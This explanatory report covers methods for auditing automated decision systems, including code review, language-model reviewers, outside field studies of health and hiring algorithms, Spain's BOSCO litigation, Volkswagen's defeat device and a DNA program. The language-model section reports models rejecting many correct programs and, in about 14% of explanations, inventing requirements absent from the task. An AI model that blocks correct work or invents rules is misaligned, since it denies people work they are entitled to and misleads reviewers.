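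Seven of the lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says and nothing more. Two of those seven spotted the bug, but the other five were ready to certify code that was wrong. The researchers found the results very encouraging after such a short course, and they may be right.

This experiment is closer to an audit of a benefit system than experiments that count crashes or security holes, because the readers had to compare code with law. But it involved few people, unfamiliar foreign law and a single bug, and it didn't test whether anyone would notice that a rule was unfair. The lawyers also had the relevant passage of law in front of them, while a reviewer of the permit rule would have to establish that no such passage exists.

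### What expert readers miss

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web uses for encryption. One computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. The code did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory, which could include passwords.

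Another member of the project reviewed the code but missed the bug before adding the code to OpenSSL at the end of 2011. The bug became public in April 2014, after Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the security company Codenomicon had found it independently at about the same time. Mehta has said that he found it while going through the code line by line. The Codenomicon engineers found it while improving a testing tool.

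The faulty code did not check that the message was as long as its stated length. The benefit program similarly has no line to handle missing incomes. Such faults are hard to see because every line present can look reasonable.

Programmers can also hide faults on purpose. The Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, invited people to write C programs that looked innocent but did something harmful. The 2008 task was to black out part of an image in a way that let someone recover the hidden content. John Meacham won with a program that read each pixel's brightness as text and replaced every digit with a zero. A white pixel, 255, became 000, while a black one, 0, stayed 0. Both looked black on screen, but anyone who opened the file as text could tell them apart by counting the zeros.

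The contest shows that a short, tidy program can hide a trick from a reader who isn't suspicious. It did not measure how often reviewers miss such tricks, and its judges knew that every entry contained one. If an organisation has a reason to deceive its auditor, a code review that finds nothing is weak evidence of honesty, and the auditor should test the program as well.

### Language models as reviewers

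Reading code carefully takes a lot of time. Finifter and Wagner cite an estimate of 200 to 500 lines per hour for a normal inspection, though they say its basis is unclear. At 200 lines per hour, one person would need 250 hours to read 50,000 lines. Language models can read code much faster, but they can raise many false alarms.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models read the description and the code and judged, without running it, whether each solution met the requirements. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted only 1% to 7% of the faulty programs, depending on the set of tasks and the instructions, but it rejected 26% to 62% of the correct ones.

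More detailed instructions often increased false alarms. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when asked for a yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its objections and propose a correction. Gemini 2.0 Flash raised fewer false alarms but missed more faults (22.5% of them on one set of tasks).

False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. Suppose a system has 1,000 functions, of which 20 are faulty, and a reviewer rejects 36% of correct functions and accepts 0.6% of faulty ones, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in one of the tests. It would reject nearly all 20 faulty functions but also about 353 correct ones, so only about one rejection in nineteen would be right.

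Jin and Chen suggest running both the original program and the model's correction on a set of tests. If the original passes, the objection was probably wrong. This should work for a claimed programming error, but not for a claim that a rule is unlawful, because the tests may contain the same unlawful rule.

Models did better when the requirements were explicit. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model and a panel of human reviewers judged whether software projects had violated stated requirements. They agreed on 85% of the decisions, though the human majority may sometimes have been wrong.

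The models in Jin and Chen's experiment are now old, and more recent ones are much more capable. During Anthropic's verification project in 2026, Claude found hundreds of bugs that existing tests had missed. That result doesn't show how often newer models raise false alarms in review, or whether they notice unfair rules. Benchmarks tend to measure other things, and one described in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) covers aspects such as function, complexity, style, documentation and defects. A reviewer checking these aspects could easily miss a discriminatory rule that works as specified.

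In about 14% of the explanations for rejecting correct programs, the models in Jin and Chen's experiment added a requirement that wasn't in the description. This type of false alarm would matter especially in a legal review, because a model that reviews a benefit program could invent a legal requirement in the same way. An auditor can guard against this by asking the model to quote the provision behind each objection and having a lawyer check it. For the permit rule, the model should quote the income limit of 1,200, and the lawyer should confirm that no other provision creates an exception.

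## Field studies that test deployed systems from outside

Many auditors never see the code, because a company keeps it secret or a ministry refuses to release it. They can still study how a system affects people once it is in use. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* describes how to do this without the developer's cooperation. The foundation concedes that such audits cannot conclusively assess a whole system. However, these audits can show the combined effect of the policy, data, program and staff, while a code review covers only the program.

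### Ways to collect evidence without the code

Researchers can test hiring for discrimination by sending employers made-up applications. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 of them to 108 of the largest US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Because researchers choose every detail of these applications, they can vary the name and keep the qualifications equally good. If applicants with distinctively Black names then get fewer calls back, worse qualifications can't be the reason.

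Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that researchers who send in invented résumés cannot observe how the employer decides, so they can't separate the effect of an algorithm from that of a recruiter. The method also doesn't suit every system. The invented benefit office takes incomes from a register, which would have no entry for a made-up person, and a false claim for benefits could be a crime.

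Automated fake users, often called sock puppets, are accounts run by a script. An auditor can give two accounts the same history, change only the stated age, and compare the job advertisements each receives. This controls the data the platform has about each user, but real people have messier histories, so it remains unclear how many of them would see the same difference. The platform may also detect and block the accounts. Eticas advises auditors to check the law and the platform's terms of service first.

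Auditors can also collect results from real users, such as screenshots or refusal letters. These results are genuine, but the auditor cannot control who volunteers or how the volunteers differ from one another. People who had a bad experience are probably more likely to volunteer, so the share of wrong decisions among volunteers is a poor estimate of the share among all users.

Finally, auditors can analyse records of past decisions. These cover real applicants in their real proportions, which makes them the best source for comparing groups. But the auditor can't vary one attribute while holding the rest constant, and groups may differ in ways the records don't show. Auditors also usually need someone to supply the records. When Eticas audited VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, it could not get the database it wanted and used a public record of homicide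 victims instead. Such a record can reveal where the system underestimated the danger, but not where it overestimated it.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

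The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, they knew the algorithm's risk score, the insurance data behind it, and later diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

A simple comparison of selection rates would have been misleading because it ignores how ill the patients were. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic selection. The selection rate for White patients was therefore about 63% of the rate for Black patients, and an auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would have suspected adverse impact against White patients.

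Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should be about equally ill. At the threshold for automatic selection, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. The disparity arose because its makers had trained it to predict patients' medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including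 difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. Whatever the reason, accurate cost predictions underestimate the needs of people who receive less care.

The researchers then estimated how many Black patients a fairer method would select. They did this in two ways, which gave quite different answers.

| Method of choosing the top 3% | Black patients among those selected |
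|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 17.7% |
| Original algorithm, after swapping patients | 46.5% |
| New model that predicts total costs | 14.1% |
| New model that predicts avoidable costs | 21.0% |
| New model that predicts active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation. The researchers took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. For the last three rows, they trained new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

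Commentators sometimes confuse the two estimates. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share from 17.7% to 46.5%, but those figures come from the swaps. In the experiments that changed the target, the share rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. The swaps probably had a larger effect partly because they used patients' actual health during the year, which no model can know in advance.

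The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with costs, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The study also tested whether human review corrected the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors' decisions made little difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

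Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the bias because they knew the software was designed to predict costs and had separate data on patients' health. With only the scores and the costs, they would have found almost no bias. They did not need the source code, and reading it might not have helped much. A line that tells the software to predict costs looks harmless to someone who doesn't know how spending differs between patients.

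The result also depends on the audit criteria. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups would have passed it. The manufacturer's choice to predict costs was reasonable in one respect, since health systems run these programmes partly to save money. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who chose a system's objective and what alternatives they considered.

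### Hiring tools that look fair on average

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company that sells hiring algorithms. The company gave them records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a recommendation, and Bommasani and colleagues believe employers are very likely to reject the others.

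Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or about 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, however, so Bommasani and colleagues recalculated the ratios for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They also corrected for the false alarms that testing hundreds of positions would produce by chance.

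| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio across all applications | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if selected at the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

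Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the difference to Dunham with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disadvantages it for finance jobs (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each type of job. The model recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance jobs. Each group gets 110 recommendations from 200 applications, so the overall impact ratio is 1. But the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 40/60, or 0.67, and the ratio for White applicants in the warehouse is 50/70, or 0.71.

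Whether a tool passes can therefore depend on which data are combined. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official example for New York City's bias-audit law appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

Small groups make separate tests harder. By the formula given earlier, an auditor needs about 385 people per group for a good chance of detecting a gap between 50% and 40%, and many positions won't have that many applicants from each group. About 60% of all applicants gave no information about their race. The researchers expect their figures to underestimate total adverse impact because of this missing data and because they had to leave out positions with too few applicants.

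The study shows less about why the gaps arose. The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. That finding doesn't necessarily contradict the new results, because the seven models may have been among the fair ones, or later applicants may have differed from the people in the data that pymetrics used to check its models.

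Bommasani and colleagues also had no data on job performance, so they can't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have met the employers' needs equally well, which matters in US law. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

### Rejection by every employer

The pymetrics records track the same person across employers, which most studies of hiring can't do. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them. This was more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect from the positions' rejection rates if each decision were independent. In a few cases the reason was a shared model, since 42 of the models served more than one employer and a model gives the same applicant the same score everywhere.

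Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess among the invented applicants that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to employers. They consider this evidence that reliance on a single vendor links the decisions of separate employers. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant may fail everywhere even if every employer decides independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality.

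They also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. This worked for only 939 applicants because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years. Each of these applicants got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Few people can apply for 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search among positions that attracted similar applicants. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An outside auditor with only the records could not have run these simulations, because they required the company to apply its models to new cases.

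### BOSCO and the Spanish electricity discount

Spain gives poor and otherwise vulnerable households an electricity discount called the *bono social*. After the government tightened the rules, all existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018. Government software called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify, using data from sources such as the tax authority and the social security system.

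Far fewer people received the discount than expected. The Free Software Foundation Europe reports in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* that the program approved close to 1.5 million recipients, down from 2.4 million under the old scheme, although an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, counted 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential ones in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). Neither gap proves that the program made mistakes, because some eligible people may never have applied. Civio blamed the software, the complicated procedure and the lack of information about refusals.

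Individual cases provided better evidence. Several people whose applications had failed contacted Civio, including a widowed pensioner who had applied on the basis of her income. According to the FSFE, the rules entitled widowed pensioners to the discount whatever their income, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also reported that the program asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require.

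One case like the widow's is enough to show that something went wrong, but not why. The programmers might have left out the rule for widowed pensioners, a database might have contained a wrong entry about her, or the application form might have sent her down the wrong route. It also doesn't show how many other people had the same problem or whether the program made different mistakes with other groups.

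Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code in September 2018. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The eventual Supreme Court judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), describes the two documents Civio then received. They were a functional analysis, which explains what the program does and how, and a set of test cases, which lists situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

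The first court to hear the case considered these documents sufficient to see how the program worked and whether it worked correctly. But a specification describes the intended program, and test cases cover only the situations their writers thought of. Civio wanted to check whether the code in use contained the conditions in the law and whether it had more errors. At the Supreme Court hearing, Civio offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision.

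The first court also found that when the databases held too little information about an applicant, BOSCO reported that it could not make the calculation, and the applicant then had to supply documents. The invented benefit office lacks this safeguard. An auditor with access to BOSCO's code could check whether the safeguard works for every type of missing information, and an auditor with access to the records could check whether applicants were really asked for their documents.

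The government had serious objections to releasing the code. Its technical experts argued that attackers could study it for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach personal data, including tax records and information on disabilities and gender-based violence. The government also claimed intellectual property in the program. Its lawyers argued that anyone who was refused could appeal, and that a court could check the refusal against the law without examining the software. Two lower courts ruled against Civio, in 2021 and 2024.

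The Supreme Court reversed these decisions on 11 September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio the code. According to Civio, the judges considered that BOSCO decides automatically, gives no reasons, and has a "multiplier effect" when it contains a mistake. A faulty rule can deny the discount to thousands of applicants, many more than an official harms by misreading one form. These points also answer the argument about appeals, since people who don't know why they were refused may not appeal, and a successful appeal corrects only one decision.

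The judges found that the government had not explained how releasing the code would damage its intellectual property, which deserves less protection when a public body owns a program and doesn't sell it. They accepted that disclosure can create security risks but noted that developers can usually foresee them and design the software accordingly. Outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses that the developers missed. The code does not contain applicants' personal data, so Civio could inspect the rules without seeing anyone's records.

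Civio says the ruling now applies to every program Spanish public bodies use that affects citizens. But the court required those bodies to weigh the specific risks of disclosure against the public interest in each case, not to publish all their code, so a ministry with a well-documented security problem might still be allowed to withhold its code.

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after requesting it, according to its report on that year. It planned to enforce the judgment in 2026. The case documents that Civio has published in *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the functional analysis and the test cases, but not the source code or any findings from it. The errors that Civio reported in 2019 therefore remain the main public evidence about how BOSCO fails.

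### Rare rules and later versions

Complaints can reveal rare faults that a random sample would probably miss. In the invented benefit office, a random sample of 1,000 decisions would miss the permit rule about 61% of the time. The rule wrongly refuses 100 people each year. If only 2% of them complain to an organisation like Civio, it will hear from two people, and one clear case is enough to prove the error.

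This works only if people can tell that a decision is wrong. The Spanish widow could compare her situation with published rules. An applicant whom a pymetrics model rejects has no such rules and never sees how other applicants scored, so the disadvantage appears only when someone analyses thousands of results together. This analysis can easily miss a rule that affects very few people, because their results barely change the average.

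Outside studies also take time, and the system may change before the results are published. The newest data in the health-care study were almost four years old when *Science* published it. The hiring records end in December 2022, a few months after another company acquired pymetrics, and the paper came out in 2026. Both studies are good evidence about the systems in use at the time, but someone who wants to know how the current versions behave has to test those versions.

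An auditor can detect changes in a deployed system more easily by regularly resubmitting a fixed set of test cases. If an answer changes, the program, its data or the staff's decisions must have changed. If all the answers stay the same, the operator may still have added a rule that none of the cases triggers. Someone with access to the code could find such a rule quickly by comparing the old and new versions line by line.

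Old versions also matter for explaining past decisions. In 2018, Civio requested the code that was in use then. If the ministry has since corrected the rule for widowed pensioners and releases only the current version, Civio will not find the error that may have caused the original refusals.

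## Case reports in which one method directed the next

A test can show that a system does something wrong without showing why, and a code reviewer can find a strange rule without knowing whether it affects anyone. In three well-documented cases, concerning car engines, DNA evidence and hiring, investigators answered the remaining question by switching methods. Volkswagen's engine controller is the clearest example of software that behaves differently when someone tests it, although it doesn't make decisions about people.

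### Volkswagen: from the road to the firmware

Regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, where a rig holds the car in place while its wheels turn on rollers. The driver follows a published speed profile, which for the standard US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres. Publishing the profile makes the test repeatable, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly how the car will be driven.

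In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesels, tested on ordinary roads with portable equipment, emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Both cars had met the limit in the laboratory, and the measurements did not show why the results differed. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, which the company later admitted.

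In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues explain how the device worked. They examined the engine controller's firmware (its stored software) and technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. The documentation for one controller ran to 8,771 pages. The logic that recognised a test was in a block innocuously labelled "customer-specific acoustic condition".

When the engine started, the controller went into test mode if temperatures and air pressure were within limits that almost any car would meet. It then tracked the distance travelled and the time elapsed. For each known test, the firmware contained two curves giving the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment. If the curves for one test allowed 3.5 to 4.5 kilometres after ten minutes, for example, a car that had covered seven kilometres by then could not be taking that test. Once the car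 had gone outside the curves for every test, the controller switched to normal driving mode.

This method had to be reliable only during laboratory tests, when leaving test mode could have exposed the device. Staying in test mode during an ordinary drive did the manufacturer little harm. General Motors had used a simpler version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the software treated running air conditioning as a sign that no test was under way.

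In normal mode, Volkswagen's controller could change the fuel injection and how much exhaust gas it fed back into the engine. Feeding back less gas increases nitrogen oxides but produces less soot, which puts less load on the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter might have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the rules required 120,000.

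The researchers then built a static analysis tool, CurveDiff, to look for the same logic in other firmware. All the firmware used the same standard function to read values from curves. CurveDiff searches for pairs of calls to this function that take the same time value as input but read different curves, and whose results serve as the lower and upper limits for another value. It then compares the curves with the published tests.

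CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 firmware images and flagged 406 of them (44%), taking less than two minutes per image on average. In 73 of the flagged images, all the test profiles were switched off. The researchers also confirmed that the test logic affected the exhaust gas settings in 247 images.

Four images from December 2014 also checked the steering angle for some of the profiles. A car on rollers drives straight ahead, so if the steering wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software treated the car as not being tested. By then, California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen.

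### A DNA program that dropped evidence

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse crime-scene samples that contain DNA from several people. The program compares two explanations of a sample, one in which the defendant contributed DNA and one in which only other people did. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the sample if the defendant contributed / probability of the sample if the defendant did not

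A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's explanation, and one below 1 supports the defence's. The program calculates a ratio for each of 15 places in the genome and multiplies them. The office describes results from 1 to 10 as "limited" support for the prosecution's explanation, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong".

Investigators used the program in over 1,300 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues report in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that the office refused for years to let defence experts see the code, even under a court order requiring the experts to keep it secret. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the office to hand over the code.

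The experts found an undisclosed function. For each DNA location, it adds up the population frequencies of the variants found there. If the total reaches 97% in any of four ethnic groups, the program leaves that location out of its calculation. The office had taken the program offline shortly after its launch in April 2011 and brought it back in June with this change. The totals sometimes exceeded 100%, which should be impossible, and dropping the data avoided the problem but did not fix it.

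Dropping a DNA location from the calculation can hurt a defendant. Suppose 14 locations give a combined likelihood ratio of 50, and a 15th gives 0.1 because the defendant's DNA fits poorly there. The ratio for all 15 is 5, or "limited" support, but dropping the last one raises it to 50, or "moderate" support. When the variants in a sample are very common, most people's DNA fits, so a mismatch can be good evidence of innocence even though a match means little.

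Reading the code showed that this could happen, but not how often. An official at the office said in 2017 that the change had not affected the program's methodology. Matthews and colleagues checked by running the program with the function on and then off. They used the 439 mixtures with known contributors from the office's validation study and found that 104 (23.7%) triggered the function. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them.

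| | People who had contributed | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Results that moved to a different verbal category | 36 (2.9%) | 115 (0.4%) |
| Results that pointed the right way only with the function off | 3 | 4 |
| Results that pointed the right way only with the function on | 1 | 5 |

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function pushed results in the wrong direction for both groups. Their tables show that it made little difference to the total number of errors, however. The program wrongly implicated a non-contributor in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons with the function on, and also in 23 with it off. Five false matches appeared, of which four had been correct exclusions and one had been inconclusive, while five others became correct exclusions. (The paper's text mentions only four of those, but its table shows five.)

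Someone who compared only the error rates before and after the change would therefore have had no reason to suspect anything. But each defendant gets a single result, and the function would have given four innocent people in this experiment an incriminating one. The researchers found no sign that the office had intended to harm defendants.

The number of real cases the function affected is harder to estimate. If each case had involved one sample like those in the validation study, the function would have dropped data in about 320 of 1,350 cases. But real samples may differ from laboratory mixtures, and most of the affected comparisons in the experiment stayed in the same category.

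### The pymetrics audit

In the summer of 2020, researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a company that uses online games to assess job applicants. It claimed that every model it deployed met the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the researchers set out to answer five questions.

| Question | Method | Finding |
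|---|---|---|
| Does the code test for bias as the documentation describes? | Reading the code | Yes, for two gender groups and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use gender or race as inputs? | Reading the code | No, only the bias test uses them |
| Can a client get a biased model past the test by supplying false or skewed data? | Reading the code and submitting such data | The auditors found no way to do it |
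| Can a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? | Examining the review procedure | The code allows it, but a second employee reviews each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the bias test? | Reading the code and running experiments | Not enough to matter in the data they examined |

The auditors read the template that pymetrics used to build models and seven completed versions of it, one of which came with its data. Every path through the standard code led to the bias test. The auditors tried to defeat the test with made-up training data, for example by including too many White men. The program either failed to produce an acceptable model or produced one that passed the test.

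While reading the code, the auditors also noticed that pymetrics replaced missing game results with the median for all players. This could distort the results of the bias test, because if one group has more missing results or tends to play differently, filling the gaps with the same value can make the groups look more alike than they are.

In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues followed this up with data on 10,786 players and found that the worry was justified. Black players tended to have more missing results than others. Men and women also differed significantly on 19 of the 64 measurements according to one statistical test, and on 30 according to another.

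Next, the auditors took the 8,120 players with complete results, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values at random, and filled the gaps using seven methods. Using the median reproduced the original data worst, and a method based on decision trees did best. The gaps in the real data weren't random, so this experiment may not show exactly how well each method works in practice.

Finally, they filled the gaps in the test data with each method in turn and recalculated the impact ratio of the company's chosen model. The model passed the four-fifths rule with each method at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, so using the median had not hidden a violation. When they trained new models, the decision-tree method gave the best impact ratio at the 80th percentile, but the resulting model identified only 68% of the client's successful employees, compared with 75% for the original.

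The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the company's choice of groups, and not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games predict job performance, how pymetrics customised models for particular clients, or how it checked models after deployment. The audit could not have ruled out the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found among real applicants.

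Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, in instalments that did not depend on the results. The university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and were free to publish, but they had to give it 30 days to fix any problem before publication. The project's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract, the budget, the lead auditor's promise not to work for a competitor, and the final report without the section on how pymetrics trains its models.

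These terms removed one reason to please the client, but pymetrics still chose what material to hand over, and four of its employees co-authored the published paper. The paper states that these employees did not alter the methods or results. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), a later audit of the same platform, also states that the fee did not influence the decision.

### What a finding tells the auditor to do next

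A tester can use a condition in the code to choose which inputs to try. Fiat used a different device from Volkswagen's. The controller in the Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide catalyst less often after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. A laboratory that knows this can run the engine for an hour and compare the emissions before and after that point. In the benefit program, a tester who sees the condition "income = 0" can try an income of 0 with each of the two permits. That takes two runs, far fewer than a random search would usually need.

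Conversely, a reader can use an odd result to decide where to look, which is especially useful when there are 8,771 pages to read. For example, when BOSCO refused a widowed pensioner, the obvious place to start was the rule for widowed pensioners.

The results of Bommasani and colleagues could guide a new review of pymetrics in the same way. The team found adverse impact on Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions, but only 2 of 64 sales positions. An auditor could therefore begin with the computing models and check whether the people in the company's bias test resembled the people who applied. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

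Once auditors have confirmed a fault, they can search for it elsewhere. The search pattern has to describe what makes the code faulty, not just how it looks in one program. CurveDiff could recognise the test logic in firmware for many car models because it searched for the comparison with two curves rather than a particular label. After finding the problem with missing incomes, an auditor could search all the office's programs for code that reads a number from the register without checking for 9,999. Searching only for the line "income < 1200" would miss a housing program with the same fault but a different income limit.

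An auditor who finds a suspicious rule will also want to know how many people it affects. If the auditor has past cases and a working copy of the program, the best way to find out is usually to run the cases with and without the rule, as Matthews and colleagues did.

Even without a working copy of the system, an auditor may be able to set an upper limit on how many people an error affected. In *Seeking the Source*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues discuss a breathalyser whose code a New Jersey court considered in 2008. If a driver's first two breaths gave inconsistent readings, the police asked for a third, and a programming error could then make the device ignore a low reading. The court noted that up to 5% of defendants might have given a third breath, so the error could not have affected more than 5% of them.

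### Tools that do this automatically

Directed test generation uses the conditions in a program to choose test inputs. The tool starts with an ordinary case, such as a childless applicant with permit A, an income of 800 and no moves. It runs the program and records the conditions that decided the outcome. Then it reverses one of them and uses a solver to find an applicant who meets the new conditions. Reversing "fewer than three moves" gives an applicant with three moves, whom the program rejects. Reversing the permit condition gives an applicant with permit B and no income, whom the program also rejects. The tool continues until it has tried every path through the program that it can reach.

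In experiments on learned models, BoxQTE found about 650 times as many discriminatory inputs in under a minute as random testing found in an hour, because it mapped each model before testing it.

Fault localisation works in the opposite direction, from failed tests to the code. The tool records which lines each test runs and ranks the lines by how closely they are associated with failure. One common formula, known as Ochiai, is

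score = f / √(F × (f + p))

where f is the number of failed tests that ran the line, p is the number of passed tests that ran it, and F is the total number of failed tests. A line that every failed test ran and no passed test ran scores 1.

The nine tests of the benefit program include two failures, one caused by the permit rule and one by the moves rule. They give these scores:

| Line | Failed tests | Passed tests | Score |
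|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse because of permit B and no income | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Add 2 points for low income | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Subtract 1 point for moves | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Refuse because of too few points | 1 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Add 1 point for children | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Grant the benefit | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The permit rule ranks first by a clear margin. The moves rule ties with the low-income line, which is correct, so someone has to compare both with the law. More tests can break the tie. If the tester adds four childless applicants with permit A, low incomes above 0 and no moves, all four tests pass, and the income line's score falls to 0.25. But adding four high earners with three moves instead would lower the moves rule's score, so the ranking depends on which tests the tester runs.

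This method needs a reliable way to recognise failures, and it can only rank lines that exist. The program wrongly refuses people with missing incomes because it has no line for handling them. If a tester correctly marks such a refusal as a failure, the tool will point to the final refusal, the line that also correctly refuses high earners.

### Where to start

Testing first makes sense when the code is very long, when the auditor can't get it, or when a learned model makes most of the decisions. Without the road measurements, few people would have had reason to search thousands of pages for an acoustic condition.

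Auditors should instead read the code first when tests are unlikely to reveal the fault, either because a rule affects very few people, because the operator can recognise a test, or because nobody knows what the output should be. The DNA program had this last problem, since scientists generally accept that a DNA mixture has no single correct likelihood ratio, even if everyone knows whose DNA is in it. A tester would have had trouble recognising that a ratio of 50 should have been 5, but someone reading the code could see that the program was discarding data.

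The best order of methods can also change during an investigation. Once Contag and colleagues knew what Volkswagen's defeat device looked like, scanning a firmware image was at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers. A regulator with access to a manufacturer's firmware could therefore scan all of it first, then test only the flagged models in the laboratory.

### When a finding misleads

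A search for a known fault can create false confidence. Contag and colleagues looked for Volkswagen's test logic in the Fiat firmware and did not find it. They discovered the timer only because they kept reading, after a German environmental group had accused the car of exceeding emission limits. CurveDiff would have missed the timer, which doesn't compare anything with a curve. CurveDiff can also miss a device spread over several functions.

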